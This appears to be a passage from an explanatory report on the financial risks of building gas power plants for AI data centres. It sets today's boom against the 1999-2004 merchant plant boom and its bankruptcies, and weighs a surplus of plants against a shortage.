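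The first arrangement is the one that worries consumer advocates. The made-up utility from the previous section spent US$2.5 billion on a gas plant for a 1 GW data centre, and its other customers draw 9 GW at the peak. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still has about US$2.1 billion of the plant's cost to recover. Including its return on that balance, it would collect about US$280 million from the remaining customers in the next year, or US$31 for each kilowatt of their peak demand. Before the data centre came, they paid US$150 per kilowatt for power plants, so this adds about a fifth.

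The utility can recover some of this loss by selling the plant's capacity and electricity. At PJM's earlier price of about US$99 per kilowatt a year, the capacity alone would bring in almost US$100 million a year. In a growing region, other customers might need the plant within a few years. The loss is much harder to recover if several data centres leave at the same time, because there would then be too much power for sale.

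Data centres have become larger customers, so a utility loses more when one leaves. The average one entering service in 2025 used nearly 80 megawatts, up from 25 megawatts in 2020, according to federal figures cited by the University of Florida. A small utility can usually absorb the loss of a shopping centre, but a 1-gigawatt campus may account for a tenth or more of its demand.

The value of a contract also depends on whether the company that signed it can pay. A promise of minimum payments from a subsidiary with no assets, or from a young AI company that loses its investors, may be worth little more than the deposit. Regulators therefore ask for collateral and guarantees from the parent company, and lenders care as much about who signed the contract as about how long it lasts.

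### The gas plant boom of 1999 to 2004

The United States has built too many gas plants before. In the 1990s, many states began to let independent companies compete with utilities. Gas was cheap, the new combined-cycle plants were more efficient than almost anything on the grid, and banks and bond investors lent freely. Many of the new owners had no long-term customers and planned to sell power at market prices. The industry calls these merchant plants.

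From 1999 to 2004, US gas capacity nearly doubled, from about 195 GW to about 370 GW. In 2002 alone, companies opened about 57 GW of gas plants, more than the entire Moody's estimate. Total generating capacity rose by about 22% over the five years, while electricity sales rose by only 7%.

The surplus held down the price of power just as fuel became expensive. Gas averaged about US$2.30 per million Btu in 1999 and about US$5.50 in 2003, which raised a combined-cycle plant's fuel cost from about US$16 to about US$38 per megawatt-hour. In the regions with the largest surpluses, owners didn't have enough left after buying fuel to pay the interest on their debts. Enron's collapse in December 2001 had also frightened lenders, so the owners couldn't borrow to cover the shortfall.

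Several of the largest builders failed. NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, Mirant with more than US$11 billion of debt. Calpine filed in December 2005 with about US$22 billion of debt, when its shares, which had traded above US$50 in 2001, were worth less than US$1. Calpine's shareholders received little more than warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price, and many of its lenders had to accept shares instead of repayment. NRG's parent, the utility company Xcel Energy, gave up its ownership and paid about US$750 million to settle with creditors.

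Households mostly escaped the losses because few of these plants were in any utility's regulated rates. Investors took the losses instead, and customers got cheaper power for a while. The plants were used more after fracking had made gas cheap again. The average combined-cycle plant produced little more than a third of what it could have in 2005, but over half in 2015.

Today's boom is much smaller relative to the system. The 45 GW is less than 4% of current US generating capacity, so it couldn't by itself create a national surplus like the one in 2004. The turbine queue also limits how many plants can open in any one year. Manufacturers have been slow to add factories because they remember how their orders collapsed after 2002. Their caution makes a glut less likely and a shortage more likely.

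Far fewer builders now rely on selling power to the market without a customer lined up. Many have either a regulator's approval or a long contract with a technology company, and Amazon or Microsoft can survive a bad investment that would have ruined Calpine. But where a project relies on a regulator's approval, the utility's customers bear the risk that investors used to bear. If the losses of 2003 happened again in Georgia, households could end up bearing much of the kind of loss that fell on Calpine's shareholders and lenders.

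An on-site plant without a grid connection has one customer, and if that customer fails, the lender is left with machinery to sell. Merchant plants didn't carry this risk, because a bankrupt plant was still connected to the grid and its new owner could sell power to anyone. Turbines would sell for a good price in 2026, when buyers face a wait until 2031, but for much less after a collapse in AI spending, because many other owners would be selling too.

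### If too few plants open

Bank of America's analysts instead fear a shortage of power. Wilden reports that they project a shortfall of more than 100 GW and expect it to increase reliance on on-site gas and batteries. In an earlier CSIS study, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) found that over 80 GW of data centre capacity then in development could open in the United States by 2030, and called the power industry's ability to serve it the biggest risk to that forecast.

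A power shortage would first cause delays, because a utility or grid operator that lacks the power to serve a data centre can usually postpone its connection. Goldman Sachs thinks some regions may have to turn data centres away. It sees the greatest risk to reliability in the mid-Atlantic states, the middle of the country and the Northwest, where few power plants are planned relative to the data centres expected. It expects little growth in Tennessee, New England and Florida, because supply there is already critically tight.

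A shortage of power plants would raise prices for all customers. Building enough plants to cover the 6.8 GW shortfall in PJM's latest auction would cost about US$17 billion at the Moody's average price, or roughly US$2 billion a year at a 10% return over 20 years. New plants wouldn't remove all of the US$6.3 billion that data centres added to that auction's cost, and they can't open in time for the year it covers. But in a region with auctions like PJM's, a moderate surplus of plants would probably cost customers less than a shortage that lasted several years.

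Blackouts are the least likely but most serious result. Grid operators would first import power, run every available plant and ask large customers to cut their use. If that failed during a heat wave or a cold night, they would have to cut power to neighbourhoods in turn. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' share of the country's summer peak demand to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027, so operators will have less spare capacity unless new plants open just as fast or data centres agree to use less power when supply is short.

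Technology companies would lose far more from a shortage of power plants than from a surplus. A 1 GW data centre without electricity loses about US$5 billion a year as its computers age, while an unneeded 1 GW gas plant costs about US$280 million a year. The companies should therefore prefer too many plants to too few, especially if somebody else pays for the extra ones. Households in PJM may want some extra plants too, but households in Georgia have good reason to ask for a signed contract before construction starts, because their utility can charge them for an idle plant.
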